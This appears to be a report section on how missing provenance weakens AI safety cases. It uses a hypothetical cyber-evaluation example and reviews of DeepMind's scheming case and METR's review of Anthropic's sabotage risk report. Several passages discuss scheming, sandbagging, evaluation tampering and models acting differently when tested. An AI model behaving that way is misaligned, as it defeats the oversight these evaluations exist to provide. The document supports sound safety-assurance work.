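Most of these entries come from logs and files that the developer had to create anyway. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM could be extended to cyber tests fairly easily, but the record would still fall short of that extended standard. The developer gives no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 4% is far below what a professional would manage. It also doesn't report any disagreement among its staff about the result, or how long they had to interpret it before the release.

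Someone needs to be responsible for updating the last row, because a correction is useful only if it reaches people who have already cited the result. After the reviewer's re-run, the developer should replace "None" with a dated note that gives the new score of 14, mentions the crashes and withdraws the claim that M stays below 5%. The original score of 8 should remain visible beside the note so that readers who follow an old citation can see which figure it used.

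## How missing provenance weakens a safety case

Model M's developer had to withdraw its claim because a reviewer used the developer's own records to find the 12 crashes. If the developer had kept fewer records, the claim might have stood, but readers would have had less reason to believe it. How much less depends on which step of the safety argument the missing records would have supported.

### From a score to a safety claim

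The developer wants to conclude that releasing M would give attackers little help. To get there from 8 successes in 200 tasks, it needs six premises:

1. The scores are right, so M really solved 8 tasks and failed 192.
2. The tested configuration had the claimed property. The March snapshot, with its filter off, would solve fewer than 5% of tasks like these.
3. The protocol bears on the hazard. A model that solves so few of these exercises would also be of little use in real attacks.
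4. The system that customers use is the same as the tested one in every way that matters to the claim.
5. The evidence is still current. Nothing since March, such as a new tool or a better harness, has made the result obsolete.
6. A reviewer can check all this.

If the first five premises are true, M would be of little help to attackers, even if nobody outside the company could confirm it. The last premise matters because a safety case has to convince someone other than its author. A reviewer who can't check a premise has to trust the developer, who wants to release the model.

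The first five premises all have to hold at once, so small doubts add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and searching them for doubts, to a fragment of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. The fragment had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. With 90% confidence in each of M's five premises, a reviewer would be only 59% confident that all of them hold.

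This multiplication assumes that the premises are independent and that the developer has no second line of argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They also found it hard to put credible numbers on such doubts, though they think trying can improve a safety case.

### Removing one item at a time

Taking away each of the six items in M's citation in turn shows which premise it supports.

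| Item removed | Premise that loses support | What a reviewer can no longer rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | Customers use the tested system | The developer tested a weaker checkpoint than the one it released |
| Fingerprint | Customers use the tested system | The customer service runs other weights under the same name |
| Protocol | The test bears on the hazard | M had no command line, or too few tokens to finish an attack |
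| Grader | The scores are right | The scoring program rejected correct answers |
| Covered dates | The evidence is current | The tests came before a change to M, or before a much better harness |
| Artefacts | A reviewer can check the rest | The citation is wrong about any of the other items |

The table doesn't include the premise that the tested configuration had the property, because several items support it together. The reviewer needs the protocol to know how many tasks and attempts the score covers, and the version pin to know which configuration the score describes.

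Losing the artefacts does the most damage because the reviewer needs them to make up for other losses. If the pin were missing, she could use the behavioural fingerprint to look for the tested snapshot, and if the dates were missing, she could check the timestamps in the logs. Without the artefacts, the citation would still contain every detail, but she would have only the developer's word for each.

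Losing two items can also be much worse than losing either alone. If the developer recorded neither a pin nor a fingerprint, a reviewer may never find out which system produced the 8 successes. Sometimes an item is unnecessary. If M's weights were public and the citation included their hash, a reviewer who ran her own copy would hardly need a fingerprint.

### Two kinds of defeater

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. The re-run in which M solved 14 of 200 tasks is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that M's success rate is above 5%. If the reviewer had instead learned that the developer tested M through an alias that now points to a newer model, that would have been an undercutting defeater. She would have known that the 8 successes came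 from a different system, but nothing new about how well the newer model hacks.

Missing provenance almost always undercuts the evidence for a claim. If a version name is missing, the reviewer should go back to what she would have believed without the test, not conclude that M is dangerous. She can still have good reason to oppose the release, because the developer has to show that M is safe. The omission may also be weak evidence against the claim if the detail would have been easy to record, since the developer may have had a reason to leave it out.

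The developer can answer an undercutting defeater by recovering the missing link or by repeating the test on the right system. A rebutting defeater is harder to answer because the developer has to show that the contrary evidence is mistaken, change the system or give up the claim.

Evidence can stop supporting a safety claim (an undercutting defeater) even when no one has made a mistake. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a regulator that certifies a hosted model and later wants to know whether the certificate still applies. The EU's AI Act and similar laws assume that an audit remains informative until someone declares a change. But if the provider updates the service under the same name without announcing it, the certificate's claim is no longer tied to the model in use. The regulator can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every use of the model as possibly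 uncertified. Both options are burdensome, and neither gives users the assurance that the certificate was supposed to provide.

### How much a doubtful link costs

An example calculation shows how quickly an undercutting doubt weakens a result. Suppose a test result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim about the deployed system is true and 0.1 if it is false. The *likelihood ratio*, the first probability divided by the second, is 9. A reviewer who began at even odds would be 90% confident in the claim after seeing the result.

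Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the result concerns the deployed system. If it concerns another system, it has a probability of 0.5 whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 2.3$$

and the reviewer ends up 70% confident.

A more decisive test hardly helps. The last column of this table is for a result that has a probability of 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false.

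| Chance that the result concerns the deployed system | Ratio for the original test | Ratio for the more decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 99 |
| 95% | 7.3 | 28 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When the link is certain, the second test's likelihood ratio is eleven times the first's. A 5% doubt about the link reduces the second test's ratio by more than two thirds. At 50% doubt, the two tests are almost equally useful, and even a perfect test could not have a ratio above 3. A developer in that position would gain much more by establishing which system it tested than by writing better tasks.

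The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that results from the other system provide no information about the deployed one. If the other system is the previous snapshot of the same model, its score is still some evidence about the deployed model, and the ratio for the original test would lie between 2.3 and 9.

### A review from public documents

Outside reviewers found both provenance and validity problems in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and it used test results to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

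*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0 and worked mainly from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

Several of their findings concern provenance:

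- **The system.** DeepMind provided no model of the system that it was assuring. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. They drew up their own description with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered just one of them, the language model.
- **The deployment.** "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
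- **The period.** DeepMind limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable.
- **Later versions.** Without controls on how the model changes, results for one version guarantee nothing about the next.
- **The records.** A model with access to internal code might be able to tamper with the evaluation software, so the results themselves could be unreliable.

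Better records would not have solved the validity problems. The reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Neither involved anyone hiding what they were doing. The reviewers also found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model must realise it needs to change a configuration file. DeepMind had also not ruled out *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance by the model.

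The reviewers judged that the results moderately confirmed that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked them in deployment. Missing provenance explains part of this difference, because nobody can judge whether a result carries over to a deployment that the developer hasn't described. The narrow range of tasks explains much of the rest. As in the dilution example, the reviewers asked how much more probable the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. Real safety cases seldom have probabilities as clear as that example's 0.9 and 0.1, and the reviewers declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective.

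To its credit, DeepMind made this criticism possible by setting out its argument step by step, releasing its evaluations as open source and listing known weaknesses. It had already noted 10 of the reviewers' 20 defeaters. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it as exploratory research.

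### A review with private access

METR had much more help from the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued in the report that the model posed very little *sabotage risk*, the risk that its autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report, saw a draft of an internal Anthropic review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly disagreed about validity, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly.

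The private answers led METR to revise its view of individual claims. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of those environments and found nothing more worrying in them. After learning this and other details about the scan, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

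Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. That slightly reduced METR's concern about the model's ability, but the errors also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

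METR also had to judge whether evidence about one version carried over to the next. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, METR concluded that the changes might be too significant for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers can't check this judgement. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, and METR reworded only one passage as a result, which was about these changes. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information.

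Some findings did not require private access. Anthropic's report cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the public system card, five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

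The evidence METR lists includes its own measurements of Opus 4.6 but no raw logs from Anthropic's experiments, so METR largely had to trust Anthropic's answers about those experiments. Anthropic could also have vetoed the entire review, a right that METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor deciding before the release would not have had that evidence.

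Even a citation of METR's review needs to specify the version. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR published a review of each version of the report, and in its summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier one.

Anyone can compare the criticism of DeepMind's safety case with the case itself, but the critics spent part of their four person-months reconstructing details that DeepMind could have supplied. METR could ask for such details, though its readers have to trust its account of the answers.

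### A study of 112 works on safety cases

Two reviews can't show how common these gaps are. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, searching four digital libraries, following references from nine starting papers, and selecting 112 works available by August 2025. The weaknesses they looked at include evaluation evidence without stated quality criteria or traceability, and comparisons with another system that don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Several of the works are not about AI, and the collection also covers literature on how to construct safety cases, so it isn't a representative sample of the cases developers have used to justify releases.

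Lee and colleagues contrast AI applications that rely on another company's model with aircraft software, which does not change after certification. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. If such a system used a hosted model, the provider could change the model while the government's own prompts and code stayed the same, and the safety case would no longer describe the system in use.

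A proposed registry would preserve approved safety cases and let oversight bodies trace changes between versions. This would help a reviewer find out what the owner had claimed and when, but the registry would not preserve the model itself.

### Objections

Provenance doesn't make a test valid, and a long record might make a poor test look rigorous. DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness were repetitive, and hashing them would not have changed that. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stable reference as necessary but not sufficient for a sound claim. Still, good records help outsiders notice when a test is invalid. Reviewers could see how similar DeepMind's tests were because DeepMind had published them.

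A large safety margin can reduce the need for precise identification. If M had solved none of the 200 tasks, the 95% interval would have extended only to 1.9%. The true rate could more than double and still be below 5%, so a reviewer might reasonably ignore a small update to the serving software. But she can rely on the margin only if she knows enough about what changed to estimate how large the effect could be. If the provider put a new model behind the same name, the score could rise from 0% to 15%. M's actual score of 4% leaves no margin, because its interval includes the 5% threshold.

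Instead of publishing the details, a developer can also let a trusted auditor inspect the records and publish only a verdict. METR's experience gives this some support. It judged that publishing the five passages Anthropic redacted would have had drawbacks for the company without significantly improving public understanding. For hazardous material, controlled access may be the only option. But the auditor still needs the version, the protocol and the logs, so the developer still has to record them.

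The auditor also has to state which version the verdict covers. METR (2026), in its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, specifies that the claims cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not Claude Mythos Preview. Without that note, readers could easily have applied the verdict to a stronger model.

The worry that easily logged evidence will crowd out better evidence is harder to answer. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what its writers wanted to show. They discuss the alignment researcher Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. They also point out that aircraft are not safe to fly merely because they don't crash in tests. Engineers test how engines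 cope with bird strikes, for example, but the safety argument also depends on their decisions throughout development.

A developer can easily hash a benchmark log, but it has no equally simple way to document whether its staff felt free to raise concerns. If reviewers reward complete records, developers may give them more benchmark scores and fewer judgements from people who know the system well. Excluding all evidence without a log or a hash would make this worse.

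Informal evidence needs provenance too, but usually much less. METR needed only a few sentences in the system card to notice that five people in Anthropic's staff survey had changed their minds. A brief description of how Anthropic conducted the follow-up would have helped METR judge whether those five had done so freely.
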